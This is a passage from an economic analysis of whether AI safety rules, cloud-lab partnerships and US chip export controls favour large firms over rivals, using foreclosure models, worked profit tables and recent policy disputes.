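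In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) studied American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They used OSHA fines as a stand-in for the cost of workplace rules and measured spending on pollution control directly. They then tested whether regulation affected wages and profits differently in industries with larger plants, more unionised workers, or more jobs in the Northeast and Midwest.

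Heavier regulation went with lower pay in industries of small, non-union plants in the South and West, but with higher pay in industries of large, unionised northern plants. At average levels of regulation, moving from no northern jobs to the highest share in the data raised pay by 5.4%. Moving from no unionisation to the highest level in the data raised the return on assets by 12.8%.

Plant size, which matters most to the usual complaint about small firms, had a much weaker effect on profits. The advantage of larger plants stopped growing at about 205 workers. Heavier regulation went with lower profits even in industries with the largest plants, if those industries were average in unionisation and location. Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised northern firms were gaining at the expense of small, non-union southern ones. But their data cover whole industries, so they can't show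 one firm taking money from another. They also admit their profit figures are poor.

Their most useful idea for judging a new rule is to separate unequal costs from unequal enforcement. A large plant may comply more cheaply than a small one even when both are treated identically. But an inspector may also visit some plants more often, or the law may set a tighter standard for new plants than for old ones, as American pollution law did. In the mid-1970s, OSHA enforced its rules more intensively per worker against small plants, but that difference had almost disappeared by 1978. The two-to-one test should therefore use the costs firms will face in practice, which may differ from those in the text of the law.

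Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law enforced since May 2018, offers better data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, measurement and other tools. It suggested that large suppliers might benefit because they have more resources for compliance and because websites that cut suppliers may keep the ones with the best products. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), follows more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, their use of outside suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the top suppliers, and concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate a market, rose by 17%.

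The rise came mainly among suppliers that use personal data, which is consistent with the law having caused it. But the whole market shrank, so a top supplier could have gained share while losing business, as Lab A did when the costs were 4 and 6. And if a website chose a large supplier because it preferred the better product, that choice had nothing to do with the supplier's compliance costs. So the law can strengthen big firms without passing the two-to-one test.

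People often cite toy testing as a rule that cost small rivals more, but without measuring the effect. After Mattel and other companies recalled toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The Act required independent laboratories to test children's products, but it let a company use its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that the company couldn't influence the results. The regulator approved several of Mattel's laboratories in 2009. Testing a design costs far more per toy for a workshop that makes fifty than for a company that makes a million. Small makers protested, and in 2011 Congress eased testing for firms that produce small batches. Mattel probably had a cost advantage, but that doesn't show that it earned more than it would have without the law. Its recalls also gave Congress a reason to act regardless of who benefited.

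### Exemptions and safety gains

An exemption for small firms can reverse the result. In the last row of the table, the 6-per-unit check applies only to Lab A, the larger firm. Lab A's profit falls to 256 and Lab B's rises to 484, the same profit that Lab A earned when the rule favoured it. If the audit costing 150 applied only to Lab A, Lab B would keep its 100 and Lab A would fall to 475. Whether a rule protects large companies can therefore depend on where its size threshold lies. A threshold can also help larger rivals by discouraging a small firm from growing past it, which this test doesn't measure.

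Politics may favour such exemptions more than Stigler's main argument suggests. He found that when the United States rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use and the largest only 3.8%. He thought this was typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence over politicians than over prices.

A rule that benefits some firms can also improve safety. Bartel and Thomas (1982), in *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries*, found that inspections increased compliance and reduced injuries, though a 10% increase in inspections cut lost workdays by only about 0.4%. OSHA's rules could also raise wages in some industries, lower them in others and prevent a few accidents. In the two-to-one example, the rule costs customers, the cloud and the labs a combined 312, so it is worth having if the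 checks prevent more harm than that, even though Lab A gains 84.

A rule may cost Lab A less than Lab B because Lab A was already behaving well. If Lab A spends 10 a unit on safety checks and Lab B spends nothing, Lab A earns 178 and Lab B earns 544. A law requiring both labs to run the checks adds nothing to Lab A's costs and brings both labs' profits to 278. Lab A clearly passes the test for raising its rival's costs, but Lab B has lost only the extra profit it made by skipping the checks.

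## Testing whether a rule helps a firm shut out rivals

A firm that works at two layers of the supply chain often sells to its own competitors, as Google does when it rents computing power to Anthropic. It can hurt a rival by refusing to supply it, which economists call vertical foreclosure. A safety rule can make this easier by giving the firm a respectable reason to refuse. Judging a rule therefore requires knowing whether the firm would profit from shutting out rivals and whether the rule would help it do so.

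Foreclosure takes several forms:

- Input foreclosure denies rivals something they need, as when a cloud provider with its own lab refuses to rent machines to other labs.
- Customer foreclosure denies rivals a buyer. If a lab has promised to buy all its computing power from one cloud, other clouds can't win its business.
- Sabotage leaves the price alone but makes the product worse, through slower machines, late delivery or awkward terms.

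*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives an example from air travel. Large US airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used for booking. Smaller airlines reportedly paid a lot to appear in these systems, which listed their flights in poor positions, and few agents looked through many screens. In 1984 the regulator tried to make the owners offer equal access.

### One monopoly profit

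In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and other scholars of the Chicago School argued that a monopolist usually gains nothing from foreclosure. Suppose one cloud is the only supplier of computing power, at a cost of 30 per unit. Many labs compete so hard that they make no profit, and customers pay 100 minus the number of units sold. The cloud earns the most by charging labs 65 per unit. It sells 35 units at a profit of 35 each, for a total of 1,225.

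If the cloud bought one lab and shut out the rest, it would still face the same customers, sell the same 35 units at 65 and earn the same 1,225. As Posner and Easterbrook put it, there is "only one monopoly profit to be made in a chain of production". Independent labs may even help the cloud by offering customers more variety or running more cheaply than its own lab would. If the argument always held, a cloud that turned a lab away on safety grounds would rarely have a commercial motive for doing so.

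### Replies to the Chicago argument

Hart and Tirole's *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990) showed that the monopolist may be unable to collect its one profit without foreclosure. Suppose the cloud bargains privately with each of only two labs. It would like to sell each lab 17.5 units at 65. But once Lab B has agreed, the cloud can do better by quietly selling Lab A 26.25 units, which lowers the market price to 56.25. The cloud and Lab A together then make 689, up from 612.5, while Lab B has paid 65 for units now worth less.

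Lab B expects this and won't pay 65. Each lab ends up with 23.3 units, the market price is 53.3, and the cloud earns 1,089. If the cloud buys Lab A and refuses to supply Lab B, it no longer has any reason to undercut itself, so it earns 1,225 again and customers pay 65. The problem grows with the number of labs. With ten, the cloud would earn only 405 without foreclosure. Rey and Tirole conclude that this kind of foreclosure protects a monopoly instead of extending it. They also report an experiment in which secret offers often led to higher output than public offers or integration did.

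In practice, clouds have competitors. If a second cloud could serve Lab B at a higher cost, the integrated firm would earn more by selling Lab B the same amount of computing that the second cloud would have sold it, at a slightly lower price. Shortages create another motive, since a cloud and a lab may merge so that the lab gets scarce capacity first. Other labs then get less, and one of them may look for its own cloud partner. The pairing of large clouds with OpenAI and Anthropic fits this pattern, but it also fits Aguirre's simpler explanation that the labs wanted enough computing power for large training runs.

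*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) studies a market with competing suppliers. If one supplier merges with a lab and stops serving other labs, the remaining supplier faces less competition and can charge them more. The weakness in this argument is that the merged supplier would be tempted to return and undercut the higher price. Hart and Tirole criticise models that assume a firm can commit itself not to do this. A safety rule could provide that commitment, because a cloud provider that has told a regulator a lab is too dangerous to serve can't easily start serving it a month later because prices have risen.

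Later work adds two more reasons for a supplier to foreclose rivals. Fumagalli and Motta (2018), in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure*, show that an integrated firm may give up profit today to deprive a rival of the money it needs to succeed. A cloud provider could have this motive if its customers might later build clouds of their own. Schutz (2010) finds that even when several integrated suppliers compete on price to sell the same input, they may all charge more than it costs them, and that this is more likely when their final products compete fiercely. So having three large clouds doesn't guarantee cheap access for independent labs.

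*The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) objects that this literature mostly proves that foreclosure can happen and gives little guidance on when it does. Advocates can therefore pick whichever model suits them. The evidence in Rey and Tirole's survey is thin and mixed. American cable operators that owned channels kept rival channels off their systems. When British regulators moved against brewers that owned pubs, the share price of Guinness, which owned none, rose. But when US Steel gained control of a vast reserve of iron ore in the early 1900s, its largest customers, the railways, seem to have benefited, though another economist disputes this.

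Hart and Tirole suggest being suspicious only of mergers that involve large or efficient firms and cut off outsiders who had been doing a lot of business with them. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* sets a stricter ideal, in which no firm works at more than one layer of the market. That goes further than Hart and Tirole's theory supports, since integration can also encourage investments that neither firm would risk alone.

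### How many customers must switch

A short calculation gives a first answer for a particular market. Suppose a cloud earns 10 on each unit it sells to a rival lab, and its own lab earns 40 on each unit. If it cuts the rival off and the rival loses 100 units of sales, the cloud loses 1,000. Each of those units that moves to its own lab brings in both margins, or 50. The firm breaks even when 20 of the 100 move. Refusal therefore pays when

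share of lost sales that move to its own lab > cloud margin / (cloud margin + lab margin)

which here is 10 / (10 + 40), or a fifth.

Sales that go to other labs don't count towards the fifth, and neither do sales the rival keeps by renting from another cloud. A lab is therefore fairly safe if it can change clouds in a week, but exposed if it has spent a year fitting its software to one cloud's own chips. The formula leaves out the higher price the firm's own lab could charge once a competitor is gone, which makes refusal more attractive, and the fines and lost reputation that make it less attractive.

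A cloud that owns only part of a lab needs more customers to switch. If it has a right to a quarter of the lab's profit, it gains 10 from the lab on each unit instead of 40, and the threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 10), or half.

Price regulation can lower the share of lost sales that must switch before refusal pays. If a regulator capped the cloud's margin at 2, that share would be 2 / 42, or less than a twentieth. If the law also forbade outright refusal, the cloud could turn to sabotage. Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, find that a dominant supplier has a reason to sabotage its rivals only when regulation constrains its price, because otherwise it can charge them more. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2017), in *Pricing to preclude sabotage in regulated industries*, show that a regulator can remove the motive by setting prices that leave the supplier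 a high margin on sales to rivals and a low one on its own final product. If the original margins in the example were reversed, four-fifths of lost sales would have to switch before refusal paid.

Whether sabotage is profitable also depends on its form. *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries* (Mandy and Sappington, 2007) finds that raising a rival's costs is typically profitable whether firms compete on price or on quantity. Reducing demand for the rival's product is profitable when firms compete on quantity but not when they compete on price, probably because the injured rival cuts its price and pushes prices down across the market. A cloud provider competing with a lab on price would therefore rather burden the lab with paperwork than make the lab's service unreliable.

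### When the cloud owns a lab

In the earlier example with two labs, each lab paid 40 to supply a unit, including the cloud's margin of 10. Suppose the cloud now owns Lab A. To keep the comparison simple, Lab A still pays the cloud 40 and still chooses how much to sell as if it were independent.

| Case | Lab A earns | The cloud earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Rule adds 6 per unit for both labs | 324 | 360 | 684 |
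| Rule adds 2 for Lab A and 10 for Lab B | 484 | 360 | 844 |
| Rule adds 6 for Lab A and nothing for Lab B | 256 | 380 | 636 |
| Cloud refuses Lab B, which rents elsewhere at the same price | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Cloud refuses Lab B, which can't rent anywhere | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |

An independent cloud would lose 40 under the unequal rule in the third row and would oppose it. The integrated firm gains 44, because Lab A's extra 84 outweighs the cloud's loss. It would still oppose the equal rule, which costs it 116. Buying Lab A reverses the cloud's position on the unequal rule, so a cloud's lobbying position before an acquisition is a poor guide to its position afterwards.

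A partial owner gains only its share of the 84, so it would favour the unequal rule only if it were entitled to more than about 48% of Lab A's profit. On these numbers, a cloud with a small stake in a lab would still side with the independent clouds.

Computing for Lab A costs the integrated firm only 30 a unit, so in practice the firm would sell more through Lab A. Its joint profit would then be 928 with the unequal rule, 878 with no rule and 755 with the equal rule, so it would still rank the three in the same order.

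The last two rows show that the profit from refusing to serve Lab B depends on whether it can go elsewhere. If other clouds serve Lab B at the same price, refusal costs the integrated firm 200. If they raise Lab B's price, as in Ordover and colleagues' model, refusal pays only when the rise is more than about 11 a unit. If nobody else may serve Lab B, refusal raises joint profit by half. A safety rule could make refusal profitable if, for example, one cloud's refusal put a lab on a shared list of unsafe customers that every other cloud had to refuse.

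### The cloud partnerships

The most detailed public account of links between cloud providers and AI labs is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. It covers Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion). The agency ordered all five companies to supply agreements and internal documents.

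The cloud providers received large ownership stakes in the labs and some rights to their revenue, so they earn part of the lab margin in the switching calculation. The labs also promised to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud over five years, and OpenAI named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. These terms could amount to customer foreclosure against other clouds. At least one agreement effectively stopped a lab from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

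Switching cloud providers is slow even where a contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to run on Microsoft's cloud, and changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

FTC staff warned that a cloud might consider limiting the computing power it sells to labs other than its partner, but they covered only three partnerships and describe their work as neither a legal nor an economic analysis. Their documents also include evidence that small labs may have gone short because capacity was scarce, which outsiders would struggle to distinguish from a deliberate refusal to sell. In 2023 one cloud wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed bursts of capacity but couldn't commit to long contracts. According to an internal document, the cause was hoarding by a few large customers with steep discounts.

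Two of the five commissioners agreed with only part of the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, sets out their position. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke called the report's significance under the new administration uncertain. The OECD's study of AI infrastructure found no completed enforcement action aimed directly at its supply chain. Regulators have had more success with mergers. In 2022 Nvidia abandoned a $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, after several authorities objected that the deal could restrict those competitors' access.

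### How a safety duty supplies the reason

A law might require cloud providers to refuse customers who could misuse computing power, and let the providers decide which customers those are. A provider with its own AI lab could then turn away a competitor and claim it was following the law, much as AT&T once resisted outside equipment by arguing that it might damage the telephone network. A regulator would find it hard to prove otherwise, because the provider would hold most of the evidence.

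The cloud might refuse to serve the rival lab without any bad intent. If a cloud with fixed-price contracts has to pay for the earlier check, at 6 a unit, its margin on the rival lab shrinks to 4, and the switching threshold falls from a fifth to 4 / 44, or an eleventh. Liability for what customers do has a similar effect. In both cases the cloud gives up less by refusing, so a small commercial advantage or a small doubt about the customer can be enough to make it refuse.

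A duty to share safety tests could also give competitors valuable information, because tests for dangerous abilities can show what a model will be able to do months before its release. FTC staff found that cloud providers already received confidential information from their partners, including customer numbers and details of how the labs built their models. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's model, and one company's internal document described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. Those labs had agreed to the partnerships, but a law requiring every lab to give its test results to its cloud provider would extend the problem to labs that had not.

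Delay can hurt a rival as much as refusal, and it is harder to challenge because there is no decision to appeal. An approval process can also affect sales quickly, as events in June 2026 showed. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

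Officials made those decisions because they feared that hackers would misuse the models, and no competitor controlled the process, so the episode wasn't foreclosure. But two weeks is a long time in a market whose leader changes every few months. If a cloud provider or a rival lab ran the approvals, it could profit by approving competitors' models slowly.

### Disputes over access

The clearest public disputes so far concern access to models, and all of them arose without a safety law. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf complained that it had wanted to keep paying and had received less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The first reason is openly commercial,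 and the second is the scarcity that Hart and Tirole describe.

In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI objected partly on safety grounds. It said that labs routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety testing.

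A year later OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had recently bought. *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no confidence that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Musk had also sued OpenAI over its non-profit mission, and a jury had ruled against him earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026).

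The switching calculation helps somewhat in judging OpenAI's motive. OpenAI keeps any Cursor customer who moves to its own coding tool, but loses any who stays with Cursor and switches to another developer's model, such as Claude. Unless many customers cared more about OpenAI's models than about Cursor, the refusal probably cost OpenAI money in the short run. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was simply trying to take Cursor's customers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was really worried about the terms of service or wanted to weaken Musk's companies over several years.

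## Who gains from rules on chips and cloud computing

Governments have regulated AI hardware for longer than models, so companies have had more time to take sides. The United States has required licences for selling certain advanced chips to China since 2022. Officials defend the controls on security grounds, because the same chips have civilian and military uses. When chips are scarce, the controls also determine which companies get them, and on that question the commercial interests of buyers and sellers differ.

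### How the chip rules work

The US Commerce Department decides who gets an export licence. Mills (2026) describes the current limits in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell chips to China. Licence applications for older chips such as the H100 face a presumption of denial, so officials normally refuse them. Since January 2026 the department has considered applications for Nvidia's H200, the generation before Blackwell, case by case. H200 sellers must accept a 25% tariff, a 50% cap on volume, outside testing and checks on the customer.

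The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act of 2025 would have added a condition about American supply to licences for chip sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. According to a critical commentary, Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a chip maker seeking a licence would have had to certify that it had given US buyers public notice and first refusal, that no US orders were waiting, and that it couldn't reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog in the following 12 months.

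Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's calculating speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Lawmakers moved to attach two other bills to the 2026 defence bill. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips after they are sold and shipped abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

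### A shortage of chips

Suppose a chip maker can supply 100 chips. US buyers want 90, and foreign buyers, all in countries of concern, want 30. The maker keeps its price steady and rations the chips. If it rations in proportion to orders, each group gets five-sixths of its order, so US buyers get 75 and foreign buyers get 25. If the law puts US buyers first, they get 90 and foreign buyers get the remaining 10.

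The maker sells 100 chips either way, so it loses only if foreign buyers pay more or if they stop buying from it permanently. The table assumes US buyers pay $30,000 a chip, foreign buyers pay 10% more, and each chip costs $7,500 to make.

| Case | US buyers get | Foreign buyers get | Seller's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply 100, shared in proportion | 75 | 25 | $2,325,000 |
| Supply 100, US buyers first | 90 | 10 | $2,280,000 |
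| Supply 100, foreign sales banned | 90 | 0 | $2,025,000 |
| Supply 130, no rule | 90 | 30 | $2,790,000 |
| Supply 130, US buyers first | 90 | 30 | $2,790,000 |
| Supply 130, foreign sales banned | 90 | 0 | $2,025,000 |

Priority costs the seller about 2% of its gross profit in a shortage and nothing otherwise. A ban costs it 13% in a shortage and 27% when chips are plentiful.

How much US buyers gain from priority depends on how severe the shortage is. When supply is between 90 and 120 chips, they gain 90 minus three-quarters of the supply, which is 15 chips at a supply of 100, 7.5 at 110 and none at 120. The gain is largest, at 22.5 chips, when supply equals US demand of 90.

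The table leaves out lasting losses. A Chinese cloud provider that can't count on American chips has reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, and may not switch back. If the chipmaker raised its price in a shortage instead of rationing, giving US buyers priority would also remove foreign bidders, so US buyers would pay less.

Based on these numbers, we would expect chip makers to oppose priority, mostly because they fear losing future customers. Large American clouds should support it. American model developers should support it more strongly, since they rent the clouds' chips and their Chinese competitors would get fewer. Meta should side with the clouds because it buys huge numbers of chips. Google has less reason to support priority because it relies heavily on chips it designs itself and now sells some of them.

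### Who backed the GAIN AI Act

Most of the companies that took a position on the bill in 2025 took the one we would expect from their interests. Reuters reported that Microsoft backed it publicly and that Anthropic also backed it. Nvidia opposed it. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported the bill, but Reuters couldn't verify this. Google and Meta took no position, which we would expect of Google but not of Meta. Amazon may have lobbied quietly, and Meta may have stayed silent, for fear of upsetting Nvidia, which decides which customers get scarce chips first.

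Nvidia's main reply was that US buyers weren't going short of chips. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, countered that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors on an August 2025 earnings call that "everything's sold out". The group also argued that if chips were plentiful, the bill would cost Nvidia nothing, because it could fill every US order and then export as before.

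That argument is right about the buyers, who gain nothing without a shortage, but less convincing about the seller. Brookings points out that a foreign buyer would negotiate knowing that an American company could take the chips, and that the public notices would help non-American chip makers bidding for the same customer. The bill also defined a backlog by "commercially standard" delivery times, so a regulator could later dispute a forecast that the seller made honestly. These problems would remain even if every US buyer had all the chips it wanted.

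Brookings also quotes executives at two of the bill's backers. In late October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power, not chips as such. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said the bottleneck might be power and might later move to chips. A company without electricity for more chips gains little from priority in buying them. If US buyers in the example could install only 75 chips, priority would give them fewer than four extra. So the two companies were either preparing for a later shortage or supporting the bill for some other reason. Amazon and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, so its commentary went against its donors' position.

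A shortage came later. In December 2026, ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* cited S&P Global Market Intelligence as finding that chip manufacturing, packaging and memory had struggled to keep up with AI demand.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from another Washington think tank, called the bill protectionism. It objected that the bill covered older chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export limits, and that the extra paperwork could also delay deliveries to American customers. It quoted White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025, a month before Huang's remark to investors, that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

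Supporters argued on security grounds that chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging lines as chips for American firms, and that advanced chips have military uses. The shortage example supports the first point, because priority for American buyers cuts foreign buyers from 25 chips to 10. But when supply is ample, foreign buyers get all 30. The bill would therefore have restricted China most when American companies wanted chips most, regardless of the military danger at the time. CSIS's description of the bill as industrial policy is fairly persuasive for that reason, though the bill could still have slowed Chinese developers during a shortage.

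The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act in October 2025. The House didn't, and Congress dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz's auction model predicts this result if Nvidia had more to lose than any one buyer had to gain.

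The licensing rules kept part of the idea. When the administration allowed H200 exports, one condition was an adequate supply of the chips in the United States, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

### The 2026 defence bill

A year later Congress was considering a ban. In the table, US buyers get 90 chips under either a ban or priority, so a cloud provider gains nothing extra from a ban. A model developer gains more from a ban because its Chinese competitors get fewer chips than they would under priority. Chip makers also lose much more under a ban. The AI OVERWATCH Act should therefore have firm support from American labs, mild support from clouds and strong opposition from Nvidia and AMD.

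Location checks involve smaller sums. A chip maker pays for the tracking system mostly once, but it also loses sales to smugglers and to customers who won't accept American tracking. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites investigations that found at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China within three months in 2025. In a shortage, Nvidia could sell most of those chips elsewhere. Nvidia has also already built a tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. A requirement modelled closely on that system would cost Nvidia little and force AMD or a new chip company to build an equivalent. Any advantage for Nvidia would probably come from the technical requirement, which the Commerce Department would write.

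The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, after giving their governments 150 days to align their own rules with US rules. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so it will probably oppose the bill. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support it, since Huawei can't compete as well without advanced machines.

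The evidence on chip makers matches the prediction. Mills, citing Politico, reports that in September Nvidia and AMD stepped up lobbying to remove or soften the AI OVERWATCH Act and to change the Chip Security Act. The evidence on model developers is mixed. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

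OpenAI and Google belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which led a letter in September urging Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill and opposing the MATCH Act. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's campaign. The letter is weak evidence of OpenAI's or Google's own position, since Nvidia and AMD are also members and a trade association rarely represents all its members equally. Still, both companies should gain from tighter limits on Chinese labs, and neither broke publicly with the letter as Anthropic did with the campaign.

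By then Nvidia had little current business in China to protect. Mills cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's reached about 50%. Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers explains part of that fall. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia already couldn't sell Blackwell chips there, so the AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly stop an administration from allowing those sales later. Nvidia probably fought for the chance to return to a market that Huang valued at $50 billion.

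Nvidia's public position then softened. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his December 3 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, which is the principle behind the GAIN AI Act. At the hearing, Banks accused him of now favouring a bill that Nvidia had paid lobbyists to defeat. Huang still argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad if the government allows it.

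Nvidia had strong reasons to sound cooperative. Congress was investigating reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes Huang admitting that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country. Nvidia's change of tone under that pressure is weak evidence of which rules it would choose.

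The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, first endorsed the chip measures on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package. The bills weren't yet law in early December.

### Customer checks for clouds

A company that can't buy a chip can often rent one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

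Checking customers has a large fixed cost, for staff and software, and a small cost per customer. Suppose the fixed part is $2 million a year. Amazon's cloud revenue is running at about $175 billion a year, so the cost would be about a thousandth of 1% of revenue. For a company that rents out $100 million of computing power a year, it would be 2%, a serious sum if the company barely makes a profit. Large clouds would gain from this difference only if it drove smaller ones out or kept new ones from starting.

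The 2024 proposal covered American providers, so a foreign customer who disliked the checks could rent from a cloud elsewhere. Foreign clouds should therefore gain, and American clouds of every size would probably oppose any version that sent customers abroad. Chip makers would have little reason to care, because the foreign clouds would need chips too. American labs might pay slightly more for computing power. They would gain if the checks slowed foreign competitors, but lose if their own cloud provider used the checks as an excuse to turn them away.

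Large cloud providers have been more willing to accept customer checks than the loss of customers alone would suggest. In its 2023 blueprint for AI regulation, Microsoft called for cloud providers to know their customers, before the Commerce Department proposed its rule. Microsoft's size makes such checks relatively inexpensive for it, and it may also have preferred one national rule to several inconsistent ones.

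Existing law limits what cloud providers may tell the government about their customers. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary, but also quotes a sponsor, John Moolenaar, saying the bill would require providers to verify who their users are. Voluntary reporting would cost a provider almost nothing, and the bill would protect it from being sued by a customer it reports. A duty to verify users would bring back the fixed cost that gives large providers an advantage. Judging who would gain requires checking whether the bill's text includes that duty.

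### Limits on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. At the Senate hearing two weeks later, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

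Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises affected companies, explains the rule. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100 chips. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share work through a network. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

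The rule applies to the chip, so a cloud in Malaysia that runs on Nvidia chips has to comply just as one in Virginia does. This closes the main loophole in the 2024 proposal, because a Chinese customer who wants American chips can't avoid the rule by moving to a foreign provider. The only clouds exempt are those using chips outside the reach of US law, such as Huawei's.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to end users headquartered in the United States need no licence, although the exporter must report them.

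The exemption gives American clouds an advantage that the two-to-one test can measure. With an American cloud and a local cloud in place of the two labs, each initially pays 40 to supply a unit. Reporting adds 1 to the American cloud's cost, and the delay and risk of a licence add 8 to the local cloud's. The American cloud's profit rises from 400 to 484, and the local cloud's falls to 225. These costs are invented, but the American cloud still gains as long as the licence costs more than twice as much as the reporting. The gain would be larger if BIS refused the licence.

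| Type of firm | Checks on American clouds only | The rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large American clouds | Small cost, some customers lost abroad | Lose large Chinese customers, gain on local rivals in five countries |
| Smaller American GPU renters | Heavier cost for their size | The same, but with less money to build abroad |
| Foreign clouds | Gain customers | Lose Chinese customers and wait for licences in five countries |
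| Chip makers | Little effect | Must find out who rents from their customers, and lose some sales |
| American labs | Slightly dearer computing | Gain, because Chinese competitors lose computing power |

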